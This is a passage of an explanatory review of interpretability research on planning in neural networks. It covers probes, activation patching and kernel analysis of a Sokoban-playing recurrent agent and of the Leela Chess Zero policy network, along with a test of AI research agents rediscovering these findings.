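| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between probes, but the trained probes did much better, particularly in the third layer. Success fell when the researchers left out the "never" edits, most of all for the agent's own path. So part of the effect came from closing off the short route, and less came from directing the agent to take the long one.

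Bush and colleagues also used edits to make the agent perform better. They collected 200 corridor levels that the agent could not solve without thinking time. Writing a single arrow into the corridor entrance, or one that pushed the near box aside, let the agent solve levels it had always failed. Random damage to the network is unlikely to do that. The edit seems to supply part of the plan that the network would otherwise need more ticks to work out.

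These experiments give good evidence that the agent's plan influences its actions. But they changed only the route, not the targets, so they don't test whether the planning would work for other goals.

For each saved version of the agent, Bush and colleagues also counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels it solved after standing still for five steps. Versions whose activations predicted future moves more accurately gained more from the extra steps. One would expect this if the network uses the time to improve its plan, but both measures could also rise simply because the agent was becoming more skilled overall.

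This kind of planning does not seem to require three layers and three ticks. Bush and colleagues found similar representations in a DRC with nine layers and one tick, in another with one layer and nine ticks, and in a network with 24 blocks and no memory. In the 24-block network, probes for box pushes became more accurate until about the tenth block, while probes for the agent's path improved until about the sixteenth. This suggests that the network computes where the boxes should go before it computes the agent's path.

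### Testing the plan on difficult levels

Around the same time, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained another DRC for two billion steps and examined it with similar probes. The two projects share one author. Taufeeque and colleagues criticised Bush and colleagues for relying on simple handcrafted levels. The criticism is fair for the interventions, but Bush and colleagues measured their probes' accuracy on ordinary levels.

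Taufeeque and colleagues used the hardest standard set of levels, and their probe for box directions reached an F1 score of 86.4%. It correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Fifty steps is a long way ahead, since half of the ordinary training levels have solutions of 30 steps or fewer. These figures exclude the first five steps of each level because the plan was still forming then.

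For their interventions, they looked for the smallest edit that would raise the probe's score for a chosen direction to a set value α. With activations h and probe weights p, the edited activations are

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h · p)

They also set the scores for the other directions to zero. Across 24,000 cases, editing a box's direction changed its movement as intended 49.3% of the time. Many failures occurred where the new direction would have trapped the box. The success rate was 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a case as successful if any of them worked. Edits to the agent's own direction succeeded only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% with three attempts.

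Differences between the levels probably explain much of why edits to the agent's path worked best for Bush and colleagues but not for Taufeeque and colleagues. Bush and colleagues gave the agent two open paths to the same boxes, so either path fitted the plan for the boxes, and they edited the whole of the short path. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the agent's current square, in levels where the boxes largely determine where the agent must walk. In a simple level with two equally good paths, their edits to the agent's direction worked too. Both sets of results fit a network that mainly plans box movements and works out the agent's steps from them.

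Taufeeque and colleagues also showed that the plan could be used outside the original network. The DRC's final weights accept only boards of the training size, so the researchers replaced them with a simple combination of probes that read the next action from every square. This allowed the recurrent layers to play on larger boards, though the modified network solved only 64 of 484 levels larger than the training boards in both dimensions.

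### Pacing in circles to gain time

At the start of a level, the agent sometimes walked in a small circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues propose that the circles give the network extra ticks to improve its plan, and that training reinforced them for this reason. Someone who saw only the agent's moves might instead attribute the circles to incompetence, or to an unintended goal of moving around.

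They found 13,702 such circles in medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps. In hard levels, the plan was less accurate than usual when a circle began, with an F1 score of 51% compared with 68% at matching times in other levels. It then improved faster, by 0.96 percentage points per step compared with 0.60. When the researchers forced the agent to stand still for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They also replaced individual circles with the same number of stationary steps, and in at least 60% of levels the agent then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more.

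The original agent had no action for standing still. The researchers trained new versions with an action for doing nothing, which carried a smaller penalty than moving. As they reduced this penalty, the agents used the action more often instead of walking, while the total number of steps spent in circles or standing still stayed roughly constant. This is the best evidence that most of the pacing serves to gain time, because a mere tendency to move would not explain the switch to standing still. Some circles remained and may have been accidental.

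Extra time helped mainly by preventing hasty moves. Six stationary steps raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7%. In levels the agent solved only with this extra time, it had previously pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. The success rate dropped slightly beyond 16 stationary steps. *Pacing outside the box*, a less technical account of the project, describes the agent finding a solution while it stands still and then carrying it out immediately.

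With the same weights, the agent can fail a level and then solve it when given a few more ticks, so any measure of its competence has to specify how much time it has.

### Can AI agents rediscover the plan?

In October 2026, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* used the Sokoban findings to test AI agents as researchers. Six AI agents in a shared research environment called Station were given a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether such agents form internal plans and how these plans guide behaviour. The AI agents had no web access and did not receive the results of Bush and colleagues, which the paper's checklist divides into 11 findings.

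Over three runs, Station recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings, or 75.8%. It was better at finding representations of future moves than at explaining how plans form or using those representations to steer the agent. It missed the finding that plans grow from both ends. Two other AI research systems did much worse. Codex Multiagent-v2 recovered 6.1%, and AI Scientist-v2 recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%, depending on the model it used. Early on, they often chose unsuitable concepts to probe for, which undermined their later experiments.

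The paper by Bush and colleagues had been public since 2025, so it may have been in the models' training data. Memory alone probably doesn't explain Station's success, since the other systems used some of the same models and recovered little. The result is weaker than an independent replication because Station's authors supplied the trained agent it studied, and one of them also worked on the original paper.

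### Whether the agent searches

Researchers still disagree about how the agent evaluates its plans. Bush and colleagues compare its procedure to a parallel search that works forward from boxes and backward from targets. Taufeeque and colleagues reserve the word "search" for a process that represents several competing plans, estimates the value of each and selects the best. They did not find such a process, but they have low confidence in this negative result.

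The researchers first looked for signs that the network assigns separate values to competing plans. A probe that read the whole board could predict the network's estimate of future reward almost perfectly, but probes on individual squares showed no sign of separate values for different routes. The researchers also compared the agent with the path-finding algorithm A*. The number of thinking steps the agent needed was not related to the number of positions A* had to examine. This is only weak evidence against search, because the agent could be searching with different rules of thumb from A*'s about what to try first.

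Some of their other observations are closer to Bush and colleagues' account. In one nearly empty level, edits made the agent push a box along a roundabout route for four steps. When the edits stopped, the agent switched to a shorter route. Something in the network evidently favours better routes, but it could do so by repeatedly correcting a single plan, without comparing two complete ones.

Under the conditions set by Bush and colleagues, correcting a plan because it would not work counts as evaluating it, so the agent can plan without searching in the stricter sense. Evaluation is the condition with the least direct support, however. The probes show a better route replacing a bad one, but not which weights cause the change or what information those weights use.

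## Testing whether future moves shape the present move in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela, is an open-source chess engine that its developers built to win games, whereas researchers trained the Sokoban networks to study planning. Leela combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and concentrates on the most promising ones. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, switched off the search and examined the network alone. Without the search, the network has to choose each move in a single pass through its layers, without the extra ticks that the Sokoban agent used to improve its plan.

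### A network with a place for every square

Leela is a transformer, like most language models, but it processes the 64 squares of the board rather than a sequence of tokens. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it keeps a list of 768 activations for each square. At the start, this list encodes which piece stands on the square, if any, and which squares a piece could reach from there in one move. Each layer updates the lists using 24 attention heads, which copy information between squares, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each square separately.

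After the last layer, the network scores every legal move and converts the scores into probabilities. A move's score depends only on the final activations at two squares, the source (where the piece starts) and the target (where it lands). Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that earlier layers store information about later moves on the squares those moves involve. Bush and colleagues made a similar guess about the Sokoban network.

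The Sokoban agents learned from reward, but Leela's network learns from a tree search. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the engine plays games against itself, and the network's policy learns to predict the proportion of search visits each candidate move received. A second output, the value, learns to predict the result of the game. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) gives the same account of a newer Leela network. Training therefore gives the network the search's conclusions, but not the lines the search examined. The network could reproduce those conclusions by looking ahead, or by recognising the kinds of position in which certain moves turn out well.

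The network is strong in either case. A bot that used only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far higher than most amateurs' ratings. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a newer network of this type with 191 million parameters, and its policy alone solved 93.5% of 10,000 puzzles.

### Selecting positions where look-ahead should matter

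Players can handle many chess positions with rules of thumb, so an average over ordinary games might hide any look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues therefore started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has a single winning first move, and the database supplies the best line of play for both sides. Each side's turn counts as one move, so in a three-move line the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

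To find the difficult puzzles, they compared Leela with a much weaker network of 390,000 parameters. They discarded a puzzle if the weak network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%, or if Leela gave any of them less than 50%. They also required the weak network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line would be nearly forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained, 2.5% of the original set.

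The researchers chose these thresholds by looking at a few puzzles, without checking which values produced the strongest results. The selection still limits what the results can show. It removes the easier positions, so the experiments can't show how often Leela looks ahead in normal play. It also removes the puzzles that Leela fails. In the conference version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues explain that they excluded these because a failed puzzle has many possible wrong lines, and they would not know which one to look for. And because the opponent's reply is nearly forced, the remaining puzzles rarely require a player to compare several replies, the task that would require the most search.

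The filter also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent replies by moving to the same square as the first move, usually to capture a piece that the player has offered.

### Patching one square at a time

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, giving check. Black's only reply is to take the knight with the pawn on h7. This opens the column Black's king is on, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. Without the rook's move, the knight move would just lose the knight.

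To find out whether Leela's choice of the knight move depends on the rook's later move, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching. This requires a second board that differs from the first in some small but decisive way. For each puzzle, they generated several hundred altered boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. They then narrowed these down:

- The alteration had to reduce Leela's probability for the original best move to less than 10%.
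- It could hardly affect the weak network's assessment of that move, since a change that even the weak network noticed would probably matter for an obvious reason.
- It could not make the player's position much better, because the original move might then lose out merely to a stronger one.

They chose the passing board that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. In the example, the altered square is h6. Any piece there blocks the rook's line to the king, so the sacrifice no longer leads to mate, although g6 and h4 are unchanged.

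The researchers patched activations from the altered board into the run on the original one, at a single square after a single layer. They measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell, where p is the move's probability:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Patching the third move's target square after layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. If Leela had originally given that move a probability of 50%, its odds would have been 1. Reducing the log odds by 1.88 multiplies the odds by e^−1.88, or about 0.15, so the probability would have fallen to 0.15 / 1.15, or 13%. An original probability of 90% would have fallen to 58%.

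For comparison, Jenner and colleagues found which of the other squares had the largest effect when patched in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the target of the first move. Patching that square lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 37%. The third move's square had more than three times that effect, even though the comparison used the most damaging of about 61 squares in every puzzle.

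The square that matters most changes through the layers. In the example, it is h6 in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late layers. The researchers expected h6 and g6 to matter, since the two boards differ at h6 and g6 directly affects the knight move's score. But if the network scored the knight move only by what surrounds g6, we wouldn't expect it to depend on h4 in the middle layers.

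The squares of the opponent's reply had no comparable importance of their own, and Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation. Or hiding the opponent's best reply from the network may not make the first move look any worse.

### How information reaches the first move

Only attention heads pass information between squares, so if the network uses what it has stored at h4, they must carry that information to g6. For every pair of squares, each head computes a weight that determines how much information passes from one to the other, for a total of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights per head.

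Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one head at a time, and L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight was the one that carries information from the target square of the third move to that of the first (from h4 to g6 in the example). When the researchers set this one weight to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

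A single attention weight having this much effect is surprising, because the network computes about 1.5 million of them for each position. But the effect was large in a minority of puzzles. In the others, Leela presumably also moves the information by other routes, or finds the move without it.

L12H12 brings information back from a future move, but another part of the network has to compute what that move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found heads whose attention follows the legal moves of one type of piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360 heads. They blocked all information leaving the third move's target square through the heads for the piece that would move there. In the example, this would mean blocking information leaving h4 through the rook heads, except to d4, where the rook starts. The network could still represent the rook's move but not what a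 rook on h4 would attack. The experiment itself used only puzzles with longer lines, so that the third move would have further consequences.

Blocking these connections reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other types of piece had little effect, as did blocking information from a random square, which suggests that the reduction was not just general damage from blocking so many connections. The network's choice of move seems to depend on what a particular piece would do on a square it has not yet reached. Of all the results on Leela, this one comes closest to meeting Bush and colleagues' condition that an agent evaluate its plans.

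The network did not have to learn all of this geometry in training, because its input already lists the squares that a piece could reach from each square. Newer networks have a component that adjusts attention to the geometry of the position. Monroe and colleagues found that, in one head of their network, this component covered a wide range of piece movements early in the game and mainly king moves late in the game. The blocking experiment shows that Leela also applies such knowledge to future positions of the pieces.

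### Reading the third move from the activations

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. They modelled it on the way L12H12 computes its weights. The probe takes the target square t of the first move, which Leela's output reveals, and gives every square y a score:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t)

Here h_y and h_t are the activations at the two squares, and U and V are matrices that the probe learns. The full formula also adds a constant that is the same for every square. The probe predicts the square with the highest score. A second probe of the same form then predicts where the piece comes from.

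The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. The probe after layer 12 identified the third move's target with 92% accuracy. With a copy of the network that had random weights, accuracy was only 15%, so the probe could not have been solving the puzzles by itself. Sandmann and colleagues later reran the test on 23,601 puzzles chosen by the same criteria and obtained 90%. They also found signs of look-ahead in puzzles that the network solves in its middle layers but gets wrong in its final output.

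As in Sokoban, the probe might still be predicting the move from useful facts about the present position, such as "a rook could give check from here". Comparison with the random copy does not rule this out, so the probe's accuracy is convincing mainly together with the patching results.

Jenner and colleagues took this probe's labels from the best line of play, so the labels depend on the goal of winning. The labels for the Sokoban probes, by contrast, recorded whatever the agent later did. The two kinds of label agree here only because the researchers kept puzzles in which Leela gives every correct move a probability of at least 50%.

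### Look-ahead or elaborate tactical patterns

These results also fit a more sceptical account, in which Leela has memorised a very large number of tactical patterns that span several moves, such as the knight sacrifice followed by the rook's mate. A network could learn to recognise this pattern from a list of conditions: the knight can reach g6, the pawn on h7 has to capture, the king is in the corner, the rook can reach h4, and nothing stands between the rook and the king. To check these conditions, the network would have to bring information from h4 to g6. Patching h4 would then disrupt the recognition, and a probe might read the rook's move from the activations.

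A network like this would still be using look-ahead, since it would choose the knight move partly because a rook can later mate from h4. But it would lack a general procedure for working out consequences in positions unlike any it had seen, because its stock of patterns would cover only the combinations that were common enough in training.

Comparing the two groups of puzzles offers some evidence on this. Jenner and colleagues generally measured much weaker effects in the 17% of puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares. The patching results had a similar pattern, and the third move's target still stood out. But in the head L12H12, zeroing the single weight now had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095. The researchers also checked whether the head was sending information to the second move's target instead, and this effect was even smaller.

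L12H12 seems to specialise in sacrifices that the opponent captures. This counts against the idea that Leela has one general mechanism for looking ahead, and the average results probably depend a good deal on the large share of sacrifices in the puzzle set. But a sacrifice can occur anywhere on the board and with many different pieces, and the rook heads matter when the future move is a rook move. Leela appears to build its tactics from reusable parts, which is more flexible than storing each tactic whole but may still not be an algorithm that would work in any position.

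### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined how the same network's behaviour varies between kinds of puzzle. Cruz labels each puzzle with one number per move, using a new number whenever a move lands on a new square. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle because the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands elsewhere.

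| Type | What happens | Effect of patching the third move's target | Importance of L12H12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | largest | high |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | intermediate | low |
| 122 | The player's second turn captures the piece that just replied | smallest | low |

No single head mattered much in 122 and 123 puzzles. Head L12H12 was more important in lines that ended in checkmate, while L12H17 was more important in lines that did not. These findings extend the evidence of specialisation that Jenner and colleagues found in their two groups of puzzles.

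Cruz also tested longer lines and found that, in five-move puzzles, patching the target of the fifth move often reduced the probability of the correct first move. The size of the effect depended on how the last three moves were related. It was large when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved elsewhere, as in 112, and small when the player captured the replying piece, as in 122. In some of these puzzles, L12H12 also carried information directly from the fifth move's target to the first move's. With a few exceptions, the same ordering held whether the three moves came at the start of the line or later. This suggests that the network applies the same mechanism at different distances into the future, which is harder to explain if it has memorised a separate pattern for each length.

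The evidence for look-ahead to the seventh move is weak. Cruz collected about 2,200 seven-move puzzles, using less strict filters because long puzzles are rare. Patching the seventh move's target square had only a small effect, and a probe for that square did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. The seventh move is the player's fourth turn, and Cruz thinks looking that far ahead is close to the limit of what the network can do. Probes also predicted the opponent's moves with high accuracy, although patching again showed no direct role for those moves.

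The evidence so far concerns a single line of play, whereas a search compares alternatives. To test whether Leela considers more than one line, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. In each line, Leela then had to give at least 70% to one reply and one third move. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, and neither line could end in checkmate at the third move. About 600 of more than four million puzzles qualified.

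Patching the third move's target in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. One would expect this if the network had followed both lines and the patch had made one look worse. Attention head L12H12 also connected each line's third move to its first, with little connection between the two lines.

The result shows that each first move depends on its own continuation, but not that Leela weighs the two plans against each other. Leela's probabilities have to add up to 100%, so anything that weakens one of two leading moves tends to strengthen the other. The two lines may affect each other only at the very end, when the network converts scores into probabilities.

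Some of Cruz's other observations favour the sceptical account. None of the four million puzzles had two first moves that both led to mate on the player's next turn, so Cruz constructed such positions by hand. In one simple example, Leela chose neither move. L12H12 still attended to the squares of both mates, but only weakly. Cruz suggests that Leela's training may not have included such positions. A general procedure for working out mates should work even without that training, although one failure is little evidence of how often Leela fails in these positions. Cruz acknowledges that these experiments cannot determine whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

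### Separate pathways for candidate moves

Patching and probing require researchers to guess where to look. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, a newer and larger Leela network, with a method that requires fewer guesses. They trained simplified layers to imitate each of BT4's attention and feed-forward layers. Each simplified layer has 16,384 components, called features, but only 30 are active on any one square. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "an opposing knight stands here" or "our bishop can reach this square".

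To trace how BT4 arrives at a move, Lin and colleagues removed the influence of one feature at a time and recorded how the move's probability changed. They call the features with the largest effects, together with those features' effects on each other, the move's reasoning pathway. In many positions, they compared the pathways for the two most probable moves, using the 100 most influential features of each. They measured overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

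| Positions compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| All | 7.05% |
| One move much more probable than the other | 1.63% |
| Two moves with similar probabilities | 8.39% |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% |
| Randomly chosen features, for comparison | 0.17% |

An overlap of 7.05% means that the two moves share about 13 of their 100 features. The pathways also had little influence on each other. In positions with a clear favourite, removing an earlier feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67.1% on average, but those in the rival pathway by only 1.8%.

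BT4 therefore processes its leading moves in parallel and largely separately. This finding agrees with Cruz's result for two lines and covers ordinary positions as well as selected puzzles. But the network's design makes some separation likely, since it scores each move from that move's own source and target squares. A network could also have separate pathways without looking ahead, for example if it scored every capture by the value of the captured piece.

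One of the individual cases is more informative about look-ahead. Lin and colleagues examined a position in which BT4 plays a knight to g6 and then mates with a rook on h4, the pattern Jenner and colleagues used as their example. Features at g6 represented the h7 pawn's defense of that square. A group of features for rook attacks was active at h4, and a feature in a late layer carried their information to g6. The same route from the future move to the present one thus appeared in two networks studied with two methods, although the second result comes from a single position.

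In another case, White could give checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture, at 35.8%. When the researchers removed White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, the probability of the winning move rose to 91.7%. It rose almost as much, to 90.6%, when they left the pawn on the board and removed the feature that detects it. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 was giving too much weight to defence. The network's judgement did not resemble a search here, because a search that tried the queen's capture would have found that it ended the game, with or without the pawn on g2.

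Such failures are rare when the mate is immediate. In larger samples, BT4 solved 99.6% of puzzles with mate in one, 97.0% with mate in two, and 70.7% with mate in five (five turns for the player). Look-ahead that becomes less reliable with distance could explain the decline, but longer combinations are probably also harder to recognise as patterns. A mate in five runs to the ninth move, counting both sides, and Cruz found only faint traces of look-ahead to the seventh move in the older network. BT4 may look further ahead, or it may often find the right first move without representing the whole line.

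None of these studies shows search in Taufeeque and colleagues' strict sense, which requires comparing the estimated values of several plans. There is good evidence that the older network represents parts of one future line and uses them, and some evidence that it does this for two lines at once. Nobody in these studies found separate estimates of how good each line is. The simplified layers that Lin and colleagues used might not reveal such estimates, because some of them account for little more than 60% of the variation in the original layer's output, and a process that compares moves could lie in the remainder.

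These experiments also don't show whether Leela's look-ahead could serve another goal. Leela learned from searches aimed at winning, and the researchers always measured the probability of a winning move. The heads that follow piece movements reflect the rules of chess, so they would be just as useful to a player trying to lose. Head L12H12 seems less neutral between goals. Cruz found that when the best line ended in checkmate but Leela preferred a different move, this head still attended mainly to the mating squares.

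## Tracing how the Sokoban agent's weights build a plan

Probing the Sokoban agent did not reveal which weights replace a bad route with a better one. Finding those weights would help settle whether the agent evaluates its plans. A decoded plan shows only what the network computed on one board, but the same weights process every board, so understanding them would let researchers predict how the agent will behave on new boards and explain why it fails on some of them.

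Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out a large part of the procedure in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) and revised their account in 2026. They studied the network that Taufeeque and colleagues had trained for their 2024 paper.

### Channels that store directions

Besides the cell state, each of the network's three layers has a second 32-channel grid of activations, called the hidden state, which it passes to the next layer and to itself at the next tick. The hidden state mattered more. Performance fell by about 21% when the researchers replaced the cell state with its average value at the start of every step, but the agent solved no levels when they did the same to the hidden state.

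Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 hidden-state channels by hand and could read many of them without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a strong activation at a square means the agent will push a box right from that square.

| Group | Channels | What the activations represent |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | the direction in which the agent will push a box off each square |
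| Agent movement | 10 | the direction in which the agent will leave each square |
| Combined path | 29 | two or more of these directions together |
| Grid next action | 4 | the agent's next move, at the agent's own square |
| Pooled next action | 4 | the agent's next move, copied to every square |
| Entity | 8 | mainly the targets, sometimes also boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | no pattern that the researchers could make out |

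The first three groups make up the 59 path channels, which together hold the plan. In some of these channels, a strongly negative rather than positive activation marks the move, and in many the map is shifted by a square or two. The researchers corrected for both.

A plan sometimes needs two directions at one square, because one box will pass through it going right and another will later go down. The network handles this with short-term channels for moves in roughly the next 10 steps and separate long-term channels for moves about 10 to 50 steps away. Until the agent pushes the first box right, the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel at that square, and a long-term channel stores the second push. After the first push, the "right" channel switches off at that square and the "down" move transfers to the short-term channel.

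To turn the plan into an action, the network copies the boxes' routes into the agent-movement channels, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand beside a box to push it (above it, for example, to push it down). The agent-movement channels also compute the agent's path to the box. The four grid-next-action channels then pick out the move planned for the agent's current square, and the pooled channels spread that move across the board, where the network's final weights use it to select the action.

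### From first segments to a complete route

The layers build these routes with kernels, which are small grids of weights that determine how much each square in one channel raises or lowers the activations at nearby squares in another. Taufeeque and colleagues describe four functions that these kernels perform.

1. **Starting.** Kernels that process the picture of the board detect the agent, boxes and targets, and activate path channels next to them. Segments from the agent and boxes point forward, along the direction of movement. Segments from a target run backward, to the squares from which a box could arrive.
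2. **Extending.** Plan-extension kernels lengthen each segment by one square at a time. Some continue in a straight line and others add a turn. The straight ones have larger weights, so a route tends to turn only when it can't go on.
3. **Pruning.** Walls produce negative activations in the path channels. The extension kernels carry these back along the segment in the same way as they carry positive ones, which weakens the route that led to the wall. At a target, a smaller negative contribution just stops the route from running past it.
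4. **Selecting.** Where short-term box channels for different directions are active at the same square, each inhibits the others, and the strongest soon suppresses the rest. Long-term channels take no part in this, so plans for later survive.

An example with invented numbers shows how these work together. A box stands at B2 and the target is at C4. The agent can push the box right to C2. From there it can push the box right again to D2, where a wall at E2 blocks it, or up through C3 to the target. Walls rule out all other routes. The box starts a "right" segment at B2 with a strength of 0.50. A straight extension passes on 0.8 of a square's strength, and a turn passes on 0.5. A route that runs into a wall gets a value of −1 there.

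| Update | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at C2, straight on gives 0.50 × 0.8 and turning up gives 0.50 × 0.5 | "right" at 0.40 suppresses "up" at 0.25 |
| 2 | straight on to D2: 0.40 × 0.8 | "right" at D2 is 0.32 |
| 3 | the route reaches the wall | "right" at E2 is −1 |
| 4 | back to D2: 0.32 − 1 × 0.8 | "right" at D2 falls to −0.48 |
| 5 | back to C2: 0.40 − 0.48 × 0.8 | "right" at C2 falls to 0.02, so "up" at 0.25 takes over |
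| 6 | straight on to C3: 0.25 × 0.8 | "up" at C3 is 0.20, and the next push reaches the target |

The blocked route disappears, and its replacement grows from the last place where the box could have turned, which programmers call backtracking. The example leaves out the segment that would meanwhile grow backward from C4. On a board this small, that segment would reach C2 almost at once and settle the choice of route before the other route reached the wall.

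The real network also extends a route by more than one square per move. It runs nine layers between moves, and its several channels for each direction let it pass a route from layer to layer. On a 20 by 20 board, routes had grown 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

### Evidence for the account

In the first test, Taufeeque and colleagues checked whether the path channels store the plan. They erased what a group of channels had kept from earlier steps and let the network recompute those channels from a single observation and the remaining channels. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the success rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because the first group is larger, they repeated the test with 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the success rate still fell by 41.3%.

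This is good evidence about where the network keeps its plan from one step to the next, but it doesn't show how important each channel is. The agent could hardly move without the next-action channels, which are among the 37, yet this kind of ablation affects them little because the network recomputes their contents at every step.

The second test checks the labels. In 10,000 situations, the researchers edited channels to try to make the agent take a different action than the one it was about to take. They counted a case as a success if this worked for any of the alternative actions.

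| Channels edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pooled next action | 99.7% |
| Grid next action | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement together | 88.1% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% |

The first two results are mostly expected, since those channels lie just before the output. The movement channels are more informative because editing them worked better than using the probes from the 2024 project, especially for the agent's own moves, where the probes had succeeded only 20.7% of the time. The 53.2% success rate for those moves probably understates how well their channels work, because they affect the action only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the researchers also counted cases where it was.

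To test whether path channels hold only information about the current board, Taufeeque and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts each channel's activations from the current positions of the agent, boxes and targets. For the box-movement channels, its predictions had an average correlation of about 21% with the real activations. This rose to 66% when they added the agent's later moves to the formula.

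The researchers tested their account of pruning most directly. In one level, a route growing backward from the target ran up a passage, turned, hit a wall and withdrew. A different route then formed and solved the level. The researchers reran the level, replacing the negative values around that wall with positive values of the same size. The route no longer withdrew, and the network planned to push the box straight through the wall.

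Taufeeque and colleagues repeated this edit in 512 levels, wherever part of a plan had lost more than half its strength in one step next to a negative square. The edit prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term channels. They point out that short-term channels also receive negative values when directions compete and when a push would make the level unsolvable, so many of those cases may not have been pruning. That is plausible, but until someone separates the cases, the evidence for pruning is much stronger for distant moves than for imminent ones.

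To test how directions compete, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes for a box. Normally, the slightly stronger route eliminated the other within two steps. When the researchers set the kernels connecting "box down" and "box right" to zero, both routes stayed active.

All of this comes from a single trained network. To see whether it was typical, the researchers trained four more from different random starting weights and searched them for planning channels with an automatic rule. The rule accepts a channel if its activations almost perfectly separate squares where a given move will happen from squares where it won't. It found 28 to 36 channels in each new network, compared with 38 in the original. Every network had both short-term and long-term channels and similar extension kernels, and most had the inhibition between directions. The rule is imperfect, with an F1 score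 of 73.7% against the hand-made labels for box and agent channels. Still, five networks are unlikely to have arrived at such similar structures by chance. The new networks share the original's architecture and training game, so they are weak evidence about what other agents learn.

In saved versions of the original network, the kernels took on this inhibitory pattern after about 19 million steps, less than 1% of training, and then mostly grew stronger.

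### Repairing a failure on large boards

An account of a mechanism is more convincing if someone can use it to fix a failure. The network trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer wall. With its final weights replaced, it can play on larger boards, but it fails on some simple levels once they are big enough. It solved a zigzag level only up to 15 by 15 squares. It solved the level with the withdrawn route at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30 or 40 by 40.

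The agent had failed on the 40 by 40 level because activations in its path channels weakened as a route grew, and beyond 10 or 15 squares the route faded out before it could connect. The kernels had become just strong enough for the distances on training boards. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by a constant, with no further training, and the agent then solved the level.

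This constant is 1.4 in the paper's main text but 1.2 in the appendix, which describes the experiment in detail and reports that at 1.4 the plan on the 40 by 40 board got stuck in a loop while activations elsewhere changed chaotically. The appendix is probably right, and the invented numbers from the example show why such a small difference could matter. If a straight extension passes on 0.8 of a square's strength, about 4% is left after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the factor to 0.96, which leaves about 54%. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 1.12, so the signal grows at every square, and a closed loop of squares could keep itself active whatever the surrounding walls contribute. The signal still fades at 0.96, which is consistent with the real network's failure on much larger boards with a constant of 1.2.

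The repair was less precise than the explanation behind it, because it scaled all of the recurrent kernels, including those that have nothing to do with extending routes. Scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well, so something outside the path channels evidently needs to be scaled with them. Even so, the researchers identified a cause of failure from the activations, changed the weights based on that, and got a more capable agent. The agent was still putting boxes on targets, so this is an unusually clear case of an edit that changes an agent's competence without changing its goal.

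### What a route's strength measures

The probes gave too little evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, and the pruning experiments supply much of what was missing. A route loses strength because it leads to a wall, and blocking the signal from the wall lets the bad route persist. This meets Bush and colleagues' condition that an agent evaluate plans by predicting their consequences, at least for simple consequences like this one.

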